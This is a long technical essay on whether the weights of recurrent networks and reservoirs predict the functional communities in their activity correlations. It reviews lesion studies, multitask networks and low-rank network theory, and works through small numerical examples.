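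This effect depends on the noise being added after the squashing function. If the noise enters before it, saturation shrinks the noise along with the signal from unit 3, and the correlation with unit 2 stays at 0.5, because correlation doesn't depend on a unit's overall amplitude. Lu and Bassett's reservoir has no noise after tanh, so a change in one unit's gain cannot alter correlations there in quite this way. Instead, it alters the correlations of downstream units. Suppose a fourth unit adds the activity of unit 1 to that of an unrelated fifth unit, which has the same variance of 2. At full gain, the fourth unit's correlation with unit 1 is 0.71. When the gain of unit 1 falls to a tenth, its variance drops to 0.02, the fifth unit dominates the sum, and the correlation falls to 0.10.

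The communities themselves can change in a network of four units. Suppose units a, b, c and d are not connected to each other, and each has private noise of variance 1. Two outside sources, p and q, connect to all four units, with weights 1, 1, −1 and −1 from p and 1, −1, 1 and −1 from q. Each source has variance 1 when active and is constant otherwise.

| Pair | Only p varies | Only q varies | Both vary |
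|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| c and d | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| a and c | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b and d | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a and d | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| b and c | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.67 |

When only p varies, the communities are {a, b} and {c, d}. When only q varies, they are {a, c} and {b, d}. When both vary, no pair has a positive correlation. This reproduces the central observation of Lu and Bassett's experiment, that the same weights can produce different communities, in a network with no training, chaos or recurrent connections. All three columns can be predicted from the weights and the input together, but not from the recurrent weights alone, which are all zero here.

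### Adding the squashing function

A network with tanh behaves almost linearly as long as its activity stays near one state. If D is the diagonal matrix of the slopes of tanh at that state, small deviations δx and δs from the average activity and the average signal follow

δx(t+1) = D W δx(t) + D W_in δs(t)

The matrix D W is the Jacobian J, which therefore takes the place of W in the covariance formula. For a signal that changes slowly, with covariance matrix Σ_s and no noise, the result is

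C ≈ (I − J)⁻¹ D W_in Σ_s W_inᵀ D (I − J)⁻ᵀ

W and W_in stay the same in every task, but D and Σ_s can change. In Lu and Bassett's experiment, the offsets changed D and the switch between chaotic systems changed Σ_s.

Only three signals enter the reservoir, so in the formula's approximation each of its 2,000 units carries a mixture of those three signals, and two units correlate strongly if they mix them in similar proportions. The input weights determine each unit's initial mixture. In a linear feed-forward network they determine the whole mixture because, as Ostojic and Fusi explain, each channel's input weights set the direction in which the activity moves when only that channel is active. In a recurrent network, each unit also receives, through J, the mixtures of the units that connect to it.

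The approximation weakens when activity moves far from its average, because the slopes then change. Neuroscientists have still used linear formulas with some success outside the range where they are expected to be accurate. For example, *Impact of Network Structure and Cellular Response on Spike Time Correlations* treats each spiking cell as a linear filter of its inputs and approximates the correlations from the connections and each cell's response. Recent mathematical work explains why this can work even when no unit stays near a fixed level.

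*Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proposed that a large random nonlinear network has the same covariance matrix as a linear network with the same weights, scaled by a suitable gain, and independent noise driving each unit. *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (Clark, 2026) derived this result. In the standard rate model, whose units change slowly, the gain for slow fluctuations is the slope of the squashing function, averaged over the values that a unit takes. The noise represents the part of each unit's activity that a linear response misses. In a chaotic network with no input, this noise comes from the chaos itself. In simulations of chaotic networks of up to 10,000 units, the formula reproduced the covariances of individual pairs, with a relative error that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of units.

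This also removes the difficulty with large spectral radii. For a random matrix with spectral radius g, convergence depends on g times the average slope, which Clark shows is below 1 in the equivalent linear network. With tanh units and no external input, this product stays close to 1 throughout the chaotic range and approaches 0.94 as g goes to infinity, because stronger weights push the units further into saturation, which lowers the average slope and almost cancels the increase in g. The series over routes therefore converges, but slowly, and long indirect routes contribute a good deal.

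Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, extended the result to spiking neurons and to units with individual gains. Their "effective connectivity" is the weight multiplied by the receiving neuron's gain and by a filter for the delay and duration of the synapse's response. In a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, their formula closely matched two example correlations across time lags. Direct connections produced faster peaks than two-step routes did, and Wakhloo and Mizera also use this difference to infer connections from activity.

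When each unit has independent noise, the correlations that random weights produce by themselves shrink in proportion to 1/√N as the network grows. Their size can be estimated from the formula for linear networks in *Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, which gives the effective number of dimensions of slow activity as a fraction (1 − g²)² of N. In a network of 2,000 units, the typical correlation is about 0.02 for g = 0.5 and about 0.12 for g = 0.9. Correlations produced by a signal that reaches all the units do not shrink with network size. Strong communities in a large network are therefore evidence of shared signals rather than of accidental clumps in random wiring. The denser and sparser patches of a random matrix do contribute to communities, as Lu and Bassett suggest they might, but the three input channels that all the units share probably contribute much more.

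Shared signals can also come from inside the network. If W contains a low-rank part, such as m nᵀ, where m and n are lists of N numbers, that part computes one weighted sum of the whole network's activity, n·x, and sends it back to every unit i with weight m_i. This sum acts like unit 3 in the example above. Two units tend to be positively correlated if their entries in m have the same sign and negatively correlated if the signs are opposite.

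Training can introduce low-rank structure or correlations among the weights, and the exact results can then stop applying. Clark assumes that the weights are independent random numbers and notes that either kind of structure would invalidate the derivation. Wakhloo and Mizera allow a low-rank part, but only if the activity it broadcasts stays steady and recovers from small disturbances. They point out that one network may meet this condition under some inputs and violate it under others. The theory therefore covers reservoirs and untrained networks better than fully trained ones. In fully trained networks, one has to measure which weights, if any, predict the correlations.

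### Which weights predict the communities in trained networks?

Tanner and colleagues made such measurements in their networks of 100 recurrent units, trained either to judge two noisy signals or to respond to a cue. They posted the work in 2023 and revised it in 2024.

Tanner and colleagues began with a simpler system that has no recurrence. Two input channels carry random signals of equal variance and connect to 100 units through random weights. Each unit has two input weights, so one can plot it as a point on a plane. Units in the same quadrant, where each weight has the same sign from unit to unit, belonged to the same community. Each quadrant also contained smaller groups that depended on which of the two weights was larger.

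The covariance formula shows why the signs of the input weights matter. With no recurrent weights and no squashing, the covariance between units is C = W_in Σ_s W_inᵀ. If the input channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between two units is the cosine of the angle between their input weight vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two vectors in the same quadrant are at most 90 degrees apart, so the units' correlation cannot be negative, and for vectors in opposite quadrants it cannot be positive.

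The rule is weaker for neighbouring quadrants. Units with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) lie in different quadrants but have a correlation of 0.98. If the weights point in all directions equally often, the correlation between two units falls smoothly as the angle between their weights grows, without a jump at the axes, so four boundaries rotated by 30 degrees should fit about as well. The signs make natural boundaries only when the weights stay away from the axes. Tanner and colleagues built an extreme case in which each unit's weights were either all 1 or all −1. Modularity was zero when all the units had the same sign and highest when half of them were negative.

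The number of sign patterns doubles with each extra channel. Ten channels give 1,024 patterns, far too many for 100 units to fill, and the sign rule fits less well as channels are added. Counting how many signs two units share worked better over a wide range of channel counts. Cosine similarity worked best, and in one test it matched the correlation matrix almost perfectly, with r = 0.99. (Here and below, r is the correlation between the corresponding entries of two matrices.) A near-perfect match is to be expected given the formula, and Tanner and colleagues also call it unsurprising.

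The match between input-weight similarity and correlation also depends on the input. If two units receive input from different channels, their input weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but the units will correlate if the channels are correlated, as X and Y are in both of Lu and Bassett's tasks. Input weights predict correlations on their own only when the channels are uncorrelated.

In recurrent networks, Tanner and colleagues report that the cosine similarity of the recurrent weights does "not do a good job" of approximating the correlation matrix, but they give no figure. The formulas suggest two reasons. Similarity of recurrent weights ignores the input, and it treats the sending units as uncorrelated. If unit 1 receives connections only from unit 3, and unit 2 only from unit 4, their weights have no similarity, but units 1 and 2 will still move together whenever units 3 and 4 do, which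 happens often in a network with strong communities.

Tanner and colleagues next replaced the recurrent weights with the Jacobian and compared its rows, where row i measures how sensitive unit i's next state is to each unit's current activity. They computed the Jacobian near fixed points, which are states at which the activity would not change, and along the trajectories the network follows while doing the task. Over 50 trained networks, row similarity near fixed points correlated with the correlation matrix at an average r of 0.13 in the judgement task and 0.18 in the cue task. Along the trajectories, the averages rose to 0.40 and 0.27.

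It makes sense that the trajectories do better, because the correlations come from activity along them. Even so, an r of 0.40 corresponds to only 16% of the variation in the correlation matrix, and 0.27 to about 7%. In one network examined more closely, r was 0.52. Grouping that network's units by the similarity of their Jacobian rows and applying the partition to the correlation matrix gave a modularity of 0.31, well above the values for shuffled partitions.

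It is less clear why the Jacobian improves on the raw weights. Simulated in steps that are a fraction a of the time constant τ, the network of Tanner and colleagues has the Jacobian

J = (1 − a) I + a D W

Each row of D W is a row of W multiplied by that unit's slope, and averaging the Jacobian along a trajectory only averages the slopes. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a row. So, if both comparisons use incoming weights, the similarity of Jacobian rows can differ from the similarity of rows of W for only two reasons. Units with zero slope have rows of zeros in D W, and the Jacobian includes the term (1 − a) I, which represents how much of each unit's own activity carries over to the next step.

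That second term puts an extra entry in position i of row i and position j of row j, so comparing the two rows brings in the direct weights W_ij and W_ji. The Jacobian may therefore predict correlations better because it includes direct connections, rather than because it captures how the current state reweights each unit's inputs. Repeating the comparison without the diagonal would show which explanation is correct.

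The input weights predicted the correlations between units about as well as the Jacobian did in the closely studied network. In one network trained on the judgement task, the cosine similarity of the units' input weights correlated with the correlations among the recurrent units at r = 0.51. Partitioning the units by input weights gave the correlation matrix a modularity of 0.33, again far above that of shuffled partitions. The network has three input channels, two for the signals and one that marks the period before the decision. It therefore has 300 input weights, compared with 10,000 entries in the recurrent weight matrix, and those 300 weights predicted roughly a quarter of the variation in the correlations.

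Training also adjusts the input weights, so this result alone could mean that training shapes them to fit the communities. Other experiments by Tanner and colleagues suggest that the influence runs mainly from input weights to communities. They found communities in their networks before any training, when all the weights were random, and traced them to the input layer. They also trained 50 networks that started from identical input weights and 50 that started from different ones. The first group ended up with more similar communities than the second, but its recurrent weights were only very slightly more similar.

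In 100 networks trained on the judgement task, the share of negative input weights rose during training, and so did the difference between a unit's two signal weights. Both changes tend to sharpen the communities already present before training. Lu and Bassett left open whether their reservoir has communities when it is untrained. Finding communities before training answers that question, but for a different kind of network and without their comparison between two signals.

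In the most direct test, Tanner and colleagues combined a single set of random input weights with many different random recurrent matrices and fed the networks random input. The resulting correlation matrices resembled each other, with an average r of 0.47, although the networks shared only their input weights. Removing the input changed the correlations greatly. This is good evidence that input weights influence the correlations, but an r of 0.47 means that the matrices share only about a fifth of their variation. The recurrent weights presumably account for much of the rest. Tanner and colleagues do not report the converse experiment, which would hold the recurrent weights fixed and vary the input weights.

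The balance between the two should depend on the strength of the recurrence. In a large random linear network where e has variance σ² at each unit, the average variance of a unit's activity is σ²/(1 − g²), a special case of a formula that Clark gives. A fraction 1 − g² of each unit's variance therefore arrives directly, and the rest comes through other units. The direct share is three-quarters at g = 0.5, where the input weights should predict the correlations well, but only 19% at g = 0.9. An r of about 0.5 therefore won't hold for all recurrent networks, and a strongly recurrent reservoir might show a much weaker link.

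Recurrence can also change the signal that a community shares. In the network trained on the judgement task, Tanner and colleagues grouped the units by the activity that the input weights alone would produce, and found that the average activity of the groups followed the current values of the two signals. After the recurrent weights had acted, the average activity of two communities instead followed the running difference between the signals, which is what the task requires. So input weights can partly predict which units belong together, but they don't show what those units compute. Lesions are needed to test whether the network uses the result.

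Tanner and colleagues also looked for the effect of input weights in brains. They treated the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex, as the cortex's input layer, and tested whether cortical regions with similar connections from the thalamus also have similar activity. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity was r = 0.5 in mice, where the thalamus predicted cortical correlations better than ten other brain areas did. In humans it was r = 0.26, and the effect was concentrated in the visual, sensory and motor regions. Nearby regions tend to have both similar connections and similar activity, which could alone produce such a link. Partitions based on the thalamus still fitted the cortex better than chance when the researchers controlled for this, but the two r values do not include that correction.

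## Do the communities matter to what the network does?

In the judgement task, where a network reports which of two noisy signals is larger on average, Tanner and colleagues found communities whose average activity follows the running difference between the signals. The correct answer depends on this difference, but the network may not get it from those communities. They could carry the information without passing it on, like a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero.

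A correlation between the communities' activity and the output does not show that the network depends on the communities. In one network, the average activity of two communities correlated with the two outputs at r = 0.77 and 0.80, but this could also happen if other units supplied the same signal to both the communities and the outputs. Tanner and colleagues trained a network on both the judgement task and the cue task, and could tell which task it was performing from the partition alone. This shows that the partition differs between tasks, but not that the network depends on it.

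Lesioning units is a more direct test, because it changes the network and shows the effect on behaviour. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, in which damage to one group of units impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a second group does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this the gold standard for establishing modularity in neuroscience. A single lesion may impair only one task because that task is harder, but difficulty cannot also explain a second lesion that has the opposite effect.

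### Cutting a community's read-out

Tanner and colleagues found four communities in a network trained on the judgement task. The average activity of one community rose with the evidence that signal 1 was larger (r = 0.78), while the average activity of another fell (r = −0.86). Across 100 more networks, these correlations averaged 0.73 and −0.74, with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.21, so the relationship was much weaker in some networks. The other two communities responded to the start and end of the period when the network has to wait before answering.

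The researchers then set the read-out weights from one community to zero. The output does not feed back into these networks, so this lesion changes only the answer and not the recurrent activity. Cutting the first community's read-out reduced accuracy to nearly 0% on trials where signal 1 was larger and did not affect the other trials. Cutting the second community's read-out did the reverse, which makes this a double dissociation between the two answers.

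In the cue task, the network has to remember a "go" or "no-go" cue over a delay. Cutting the read-out of one community lowered accuracy after the go cue but not after the no-go cue. Tanner and colleagues do not report a community with the opposite effect, so this result is weaker.

### How much of this follows from the read-out?

The lesioned network's accuracy of nearly 0% on one type of trial is far below the roughly 50% expected of a network that had lost all information about the signals. The way the read-out turns activity into a choice can explain this low accuracy.

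The network has one output for each answer and chooses the larger. Apart from a constant, its choice depends on the sign of

d = y₁ − y₂ = Σ_i (W_out,1i − W_out,2i) x_i

The network chooses answer 1 when d is positive and answer 2 when it is negative. The term in brackets is the net weight of unit i, which is positive if the unit's activity favours answer 1.

Suppose community A has a total net weight of 1 and community B has −1. On each trial, the community that favours the correct answer has an activity of 0.8, and the other has 0.2.

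| | Signal 1 larger | Signal 2 larger |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Activity of B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| d in the intact network | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| d with A's read-out cut | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| d with A held at its average of 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

With A's read-out cut, d is always negative, so the network always chooses answer 2. It is right on every trial of one type and wrong on every trial of the other, as in the experiment. But B's activity still differs between the two types of trial, so adding a constant of 0.5 to d would restore perfect accuracy. Holding A at its average activity has the same effect (last row). The lesion therefore shows that the read-out relies on A to favour answer 1, but not that A is the only source of evidence for that answer.

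The effect of a lesion also depends on the level of activity, which correlations don't measure. If we subtract 0.5 from every activity in the example, each community alternates between 0.3 and −0.3. This doesn't change the correlations, the communities or d in the intact network. But cutting A's read-out now leaves d at 0.3 and −0.3, and the network makes no errors. So we can't predict from the correlation matrix alone whether a lesion will severely impair the network or do no harm.

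Removing units according to their read-out weights can produce the same dissociation, without computing any correlations. If activity is never negative, removing every unit with a positive net weight leaves a sum that cannot be positive, so the network can no longer choose answer 1 unless the constant favours it. Tanner and colleagues' experiment adds the finding that communities found from activity alone largely match the groups that the read-out weights define. Training makes this match likely because it changes the read-out weights of units with similar activity in similar ways. The match was not guaranteed, though, since training could have left one community with little influence on the output.

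Tanner and colleagues do not report lesions of random groups of the same size. In the example, a random lesion that removed half of each community would reduce d to 0.3 and −0.3 without changing any answers. Random lesions would therefore probably do less harm than the community lesions and spread it more evenly across the two types of trial. The number of units removed is also unlikely to explain the result, because lesioning the two communities has opposite effects. A harder test would compare the communities with groups chosen by read-out weight, or by how strongly each unit alone follows the evidence. This would show whether knowing the communities adds anything to what is known about the individual units.

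### Lesions within the recurrent network

Cutting the read-out does not change how the network computes the running difference, so it cannot show whether the communities help with that computation. Tanner and colleagues therefore also cut recurrent connections.

Networks trained on the judgement task store the accumulated evidence on an approximate line attractor, a row of states at which the activity can come to rest. Positions near opposite ends of the line represent strong evidence for signal 1 or signal 2, and the decision boundary, where the two outputs are equal, lies between them. The researchers held one signal at 4, which pushed the activity far from the boundary, and measured its final distance from the boundary as they cut more and more connections. They cut the positive connections within a chosen group of units, starting with the largest.

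Across 100 networks, cutting connections within the first group brought the resting state closer to the boundary when signal 1 was high, but had little effect when signal 2 was high. Cutting connections within the second group did the opposite. The difference was clear after 200 cuts.

However, Tanner and colleagues defined these groups by input weights, not as functional communities. One version grouped units by the sign of their weight from one of the signals, and another by which signal had the larger weight. If units with positive weights from signal 1 excite one another, they amplify that signal, so cutting the connections between them should weaken the response to it. The experiment is good evidence that input weights can identify units that process a signal together. It does not test groups found from correlations, and Tanner and colleagues do not compare these cuts with cutting the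 same number of positive connections elsewhere.

Another experiment did use the correlations. Tanner and colleagues lesioned each of the 100 units in turn by removing its incoming and outgoing connections. They started the network from 625 states, arranged in a 25-by-25 grid across the range of activity seen in the task, and ran it for one step. For each starting state, they measured the distance between the states that the lesioned and intact networks reached. They then correlated these distances between every pair of units to measure how similar the lesions' effects were.

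Units with correlated activity tended to have similar lesion effects, with r = 0.59 in the cue task and 0.26 in the judgement task. But these correlations in activity accounted for only about 35% and 7% of the variation in lesion similarity, respectively. The functional communities also fitted the lesion similarities better than 1,000 shuffled partitions did.

Part of this relationship follows from the method. If a is the size of the time step relative to τ, and D_j is the slope of the squashing function at unit j, removing unit i's outgoing connections changes unit j by approximately a D_j W_ji x_i. The distance across all the other units is therefore about

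a |x_i| √[ Σ_j (D_j W_ji)² ]

If the slopes vary little across the grid, everything except |x_i| is roughly constant for a given unit, and correlating the distances removes constant factors. The comparison then mainly measures whether two units are active at the same points on the grid, which is close to what functional connectivity already measures. Removing the incoming connections adds another contribution, but that contribution also depends on the signals that drive the unit.

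The measure also ignores the direction of the effect. If two units have identical activity but one excites a target and the other inhibits it by the same amount, their lesions move the network in opposite directions by similar distances. Under this measure, the lesions would count as similar. Comparing the directions would be a stronger test, because the direction depends on where a unit sends its output.

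### Lesions in networks that perform many tasks

Other researchers have lesioned groups of units in networks that perform many tasks. In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained networks on 20 related tasks, including decisions, memory tasks and visual discriminations. The Simons Foundation's *Multitasking Neural Networks Balance Specialization With Flexibility* (2019) reports that the trained networks had clusters of units active in different subsets of the tasks, and that the researchers inactivated each cluster to see what it did.

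Yang and colleagues clustered units by task variance, which measures how much a unit's activity varies across the possible stimuli in a task. They calculated this for each unit in every task and grouped units with similar profiles. These clusters are not communities in the sense used so far, because two units can have the same task variance in every task even if their activity is uncorrelated or moves in opposite directions. For example, the two communities that follow opposite evidence in Tanner and colleagues' judgement task would probably have similar task variance, so this method would tend to put them in one cluster. Lesioning that cluster would impair the whole task, not just the one answer that lesioning a single community impairs.

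Yang and colleagues found that lesions to different clusters affected different sets of tasks. In one network, they examined two tasks that each present two kinds of stimulus and require the network to ignore one. Lesioning the group of units active mainly in the first task made the network fail that task without affecting the others. The same was true of a second group and the second task. Lesioning a third group, which was active in both tasks, impaired all the decision tasks.

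In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) investigated why the effects were so selective. They trained networks on 15 similar tasks, divided each task into periods, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding, and calculated each unit's variance separately for each period. Apart from noise, the input is constant within a period, so one can find the network's fixed points, the states at which its activity does not change, and see how they guide the activity.

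Tasks that required similar computations often shared an arrangement of fixed points, which Driscoll and colleagues call a dynamical motif. One motif is a ring attractor, a ring of fixed points that can store any direction around a circle. Another is a decision boundary that sends activity towards one of two categories. To test whether two tasks shared a motif, the researchers changed the input that specifies the task from the first task's value to the second's in steps of 5% and tracked the relevant fixed point. If it moved smoothly and kept its stability, they considered the motif shared.

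In delayed-response tasks, the ring attractor stores the direction without affecting the output until the signal to respond arrives. The ring then rotates in the space of possible activity so that the read-out can detect the stored direction. Lesioning one cluster largely prevented this rotation and impaired only the delayed-response tasks, but barely changed the fixed points used during the stimulus. Lesioning another cluster disrupted tasks in which the network must respond in the direction opposite to the stimulus, but barely changed the fixed points of tasks in which it responds in the same direction.

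Driscoll and colleagues' lesions are stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy alone would be, because they show which step of a computation failed. The researchers also found that the pattern of which task periods shared units was more similar among trained networks than between trained and untrained ones. The pattern therefore did not come only from the inputs or the architecture.

Driscoll and colleagues show only six example lesions, all in one network of 128 units, although they examined three to five networks for each setting and found consistent results. The number of clusters depends on where they cut a branching diagram of similarities, a threshold they call arbitrary. For two of the six lesions, they combined neighbouring clusters. The experiments show that some groups of units matter to specific computations, but not that maximising the modularity of a correlation matrix would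 find the same groups.

### Grouping units by what they do

A model of part of the macaque brain shows how to compare lesions of equal size. In *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons*, Guglielmi, Albertini and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network to reproduce the recorded activity of 355 neurons in three brain areas, with one unit per neuron. Some of these neurons were mirror neurons, which are active both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. The researchers grouped the units in advance by whether the matching neuron was a mirror neuron and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

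They then silenced increasing numbers of units from each group and compared the groups at equal numbers. They repeated this with 50 random selections in each of 20 networks. In areas F5 and F6, silencing excitatory non-mirror units made it harder to decode the monkey's own action from the network's activity than silencing excitatory mirror units. In area AIP, silencing excitatory mirror units had the greater effect on decoding the actions of others.

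These differences barely showed in the wiring. Mirror units were about as likely to connect to non-mirror units as to each other, and the two groups did not differ significantly in their number of connections or in how central they were. So a division of units can predict lesion effects without matching communities in the weights.

However, Guglielmi and colleagues measured the effects with a separate classifier that read the network's activity, because the model had no task of its own. Silencing units removes their activity from the classifier's input and also changes the rest of the network. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the silenced units carried or supported information about the action, but not that the network used that information to act.

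*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* tested behaviour directly, though it started from weights.

This 2025 study trained networks to navigate by reinforcement learning, encouraged them to form modules, and detected the modules from the weights. In a less strongly regularised network, disabling one module reduced up and down movements by 91%, and disabling another reduced left and right movements by 42%. In environments with moving obstacles, disabling modules made the networks succeed less often overall but did not raise the share of actions that led to failure, so the remaining module could evidently still produce sensible actions.

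### Can a network be divided if its units have several functions?

Many units take part in several functions, and activity often varies continuously across a population rather than falling into distinct groups. Both are reasons against dividing a network into communities, since a partition puts each unit in exactly one. Tanner and colleagues contrast such a partition with principal component analysis, which describes activity by a few shared patterns to which every unit contributes. When Driscoll and colleagues compared pairs of tasks by starting state and direction of movement, the pairs varied continuously rather than splitting into two clusters.

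Tanner and colleagues reply with an idea from Herbert Simon's 1962 paper *The Architecture of Complexity*. Simon argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning their parts interact but are independent enough that we can understand the system by studying each part separately. On this view, a lesion may affect other functions as long as its main effects are fairly isolated, and one can measure how isolated they are. The reinforcement-learning network, for instance, separates vertical and horizontal movement unevenly, but well enough for the division to be useful.

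Functional communities can also accommodate a unit with several functions, because the partition can change with the task. Tanner and colleagues interpret the different partitions in their two-task network this way. But this flexibility limits what a lesion can show. In Lu and Bassett's reservoir, every unit belongs to one community in the Lorenz task and another in the Rössler task. Removing a Lorenz community therefore also removes units from the Rössler communities, so there is no reason to expect the lesion to impair only the Lorenz task.

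The harder case is a network in which no division of the units separates the functions. Suppose one task uses a signal p, another uses a signal q, and two units carry mixtures of them:

x₁ = (p + q)/√2 and x₂ = (p − q)/√2

Deleting either unit damages both tasks. Yet the tasks are completely separable, because the sum of the units' activities, x₁ + x₂, depends only on p, and the difference, x₁ − x₂, depends only on q. Subtracting the average of x₁ and x₂ from both units removes p and leaves q intact. Functional connectivity would not reveal this organisation, because the correlation between the two units is zero if p and q are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

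Saha and colleagues looked for this kind of separation in recurrent networks trained on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks. They compared responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus with judging which of two stimuli is stronger, two tasks with no computation in common. They trained a matrix Q to transform the activity into new coordinates, with one block sufficient for each task and a third block for everything else. To lesion a block, they applied Q at every step, set the block to zero and transformed the result back. They scored how well each lesion impaired the block's own task while sparing the other.

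They used three increasingly flexible forms of Q. The first could only sort the units into groups, the second could rotate the coordinates, and the third could also stretch and skew them within limits. They tested networks with tanh activations and networks with softplus activations, which are always positive and do not level off for large inputs.

| What the lesion removes | Softplus score | Tanh score |
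|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Coordinates after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Coordinates after a general linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Groups of units captured most of the separation in the softplus network but none of it in the tanh network, where searching for a better grouping raised the score only to 0.08. Yang and colleagues had similarly found that most of their softplus networks formed more than five clusters, while most of their tanh networks formed only two, the minimum their method allowed.

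Driscoll and colleagues offer an explanation. A network can prevent two computations from interfering by placing their patterns of activity at right angles, which means that the products of the units' activities in the two patterns add up to zero. If activity can't be negative, neither can the products, so each must be zero. No unit can then be active in both patterns, and the network has to use separate units. With tanh, positive and negative products can cancel, as they do for the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), so both computations can use every unit. Penalties on high activity during training also favour separate units in networks with positive activity.

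Saha and colleagues' results also weaken one of Tanner and colleagues' arguments for communities. Tanner and colleagues argue that one can remove a community but not a principal component, because every unit contributes to every component. This is an obstacle in a brain, where an experimenter has to silence cells. But in a simulation, one can subtract a single component from the activity at each step without deleting any units or changing the components at right angles to it at that moment.

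But it is also easier to find some separation when the activity can be transformed more freely, and Saha and colleagues trained Q to find it. They tested the lesions on data not used for training to guard against a chance result. Their main comparison uses two tasks that have nothing in common, though, and tasks that share computations should be harder to separate. A score of 0.47 also leaves considerable overlap.

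Simon's idea therefore supports grouping units in the softplus network, where the groups are imperfect but useful, though not in the tanh network, where lesioning them has no selective effect. Lu and Bassett's reservoir also uses tanh, although its recurrent weights are random rather than trained. One could test whether its communities matter by removing a Lorenz community, removing random groups of the same size, and comparing how well the reservoir still reproduces each attractor.

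## Can the learned organisation be read from the weights after all?

Lu and Bassett count only the recurrent weights W as structural connections. Training leaves those unchanged but alters the closed-loop matrix, which governs the reservoir once it runs on its own output. The full set of weights therefore contains what the reservoir learned. Reading it from the weights is harder, and most available methods also need some knowledge of the network's activity.

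### What training adds to a reservoir

The closed-loop matrix adds the product W_in W_out to W. W_in has three columns and W_out has three rows, one for each variable of the signal. Their product has four million entries, but its rank is at most 3, because it reduces the activity of all 2,000 units to three numbers and then feeds those numbers back to the units. A unit whose input is X gets back the output for X, multiplied by its input weight, so all such units have the same row in the product, apart from a scale factor.

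This product contains everything that training contributed. If Lu and Bassett had trained the same reservoir on two other chaotic systems, W would have been identical, so no analysis of W alone could show which systems a reservoir has learned. The product is easy to find because only 2% of the entries of W are non-zero, so about 98% of the entries of the closed-loop matrix contain only the learned part. Given only that matrix, one could see that the rows of two units that receive the same variable are proportional in about 96% of the columns.

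Part of Lu and Bassett's argument still holds, because the closed-loop matrix is the same for both tasks and the difference between them still lies in the reservoir's state. A complete analysis of the weights would show that the reservoir has both attractors and which starting states lead to each, but the correlations depend on which attractor the reservoir is on at a given moment, and the analysis would not show that.

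Whether an imitation lasts also depends on the reservoir's state. Lu and Bassett assess this with transversal Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast, after a small disturbance, the self-running reservoir returns to the set of states it learned or drifts away from it. The exponents depend on the Jacobian of the closed loop, D(W + W_in W_out), where D again holds the slopes of tanh. These slopes change from step to step, so computing the exponents requires following the reservoir along its path.

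### How overlaps between weight vectors shape behaviour

Low-rank matrices are much easier to analyse than arbitrary ones. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose weight matrix is the sum of a random part and a low-rank part, and found that the angles between a few vectors predict much of the networks' behaviour. They also point out that each feedback loop from a read-out adds a rank-one term to the weights, which is how the product W_in W_out arises.

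The simplest case has rank one, with no random part and no biases. The weights are W_ij = m_i n_j / N, so all the feedback passes through one weighted sum of the activity, κ = (1/N) Σ_j n_j x_j. Substituting this into the update equation gives

κ(t+1) = (1/N) Σ_j n_j tanh(m_j κ(t))

so a single number now describes the whole network. When κ is small, tanh(m_j κ) is close to m_j κ, and each step multiplies κ by the overlap (1/N) Σ_j m_j n_j. If the overlap is between 0 and 1, κ shrinks to zero. If it is above 1, κ grows until tanh levels off, and the network settles into one of two stable states with opposite signs.

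Two networks of four units, a, b, c and d, show how much depends on the overlap:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| m | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| n | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 2, −2, −2, 2 |
| Weights | eight of 0.5, eight of −0.5 | eight of 0.5, eight of −0.5 |
| Overlap | 2 | 0 |
| κ, starting from 0.1 | 0.20, 0.39, 0.75, 1.27, … 1.915 | 0, 0, 0, … |

Network 1 keeps the sign of its starting value indefinitely, while Network 2 loses it after one step. In both networks, every row and column has two positive and two negative weights, so the average weight of a unit's connections does not distinguish the two networks. Correlations may not distinguish them either, because both networks share the same m, so their recurrent weights push a and b in one direction and c and d in the other. Functional connectivity can reveal this grouping, but whether a network keeps the sign depends on how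 m aligns with n.

Network 1 is also a small version of Lu and Bassett's switching experiment. Suppose it rests at κ = −1.915 and a cue adds 1 to the input of a and b and subtracts 1 from the input of c and d. After three steps κ has risen to 0.32, and when the cue ends, κ climbs to 1.915 and stays there. No weight has changed, but in this case we can use m and n to calculate both resting states and the cue needed to switch between them.

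Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that adding a random part to the low-rank weights scatters the inputs to individual units, which weakens the response to κ. A strong enough random part makes the activity chaotic. When the random and low-rank parts have comparable strength, the network can fluctuate chaotically around either of two average states. They also used the theory to design networks for four tasks. Rank two was enough for a task in which a cue determines which of two signals the network must accumulate.

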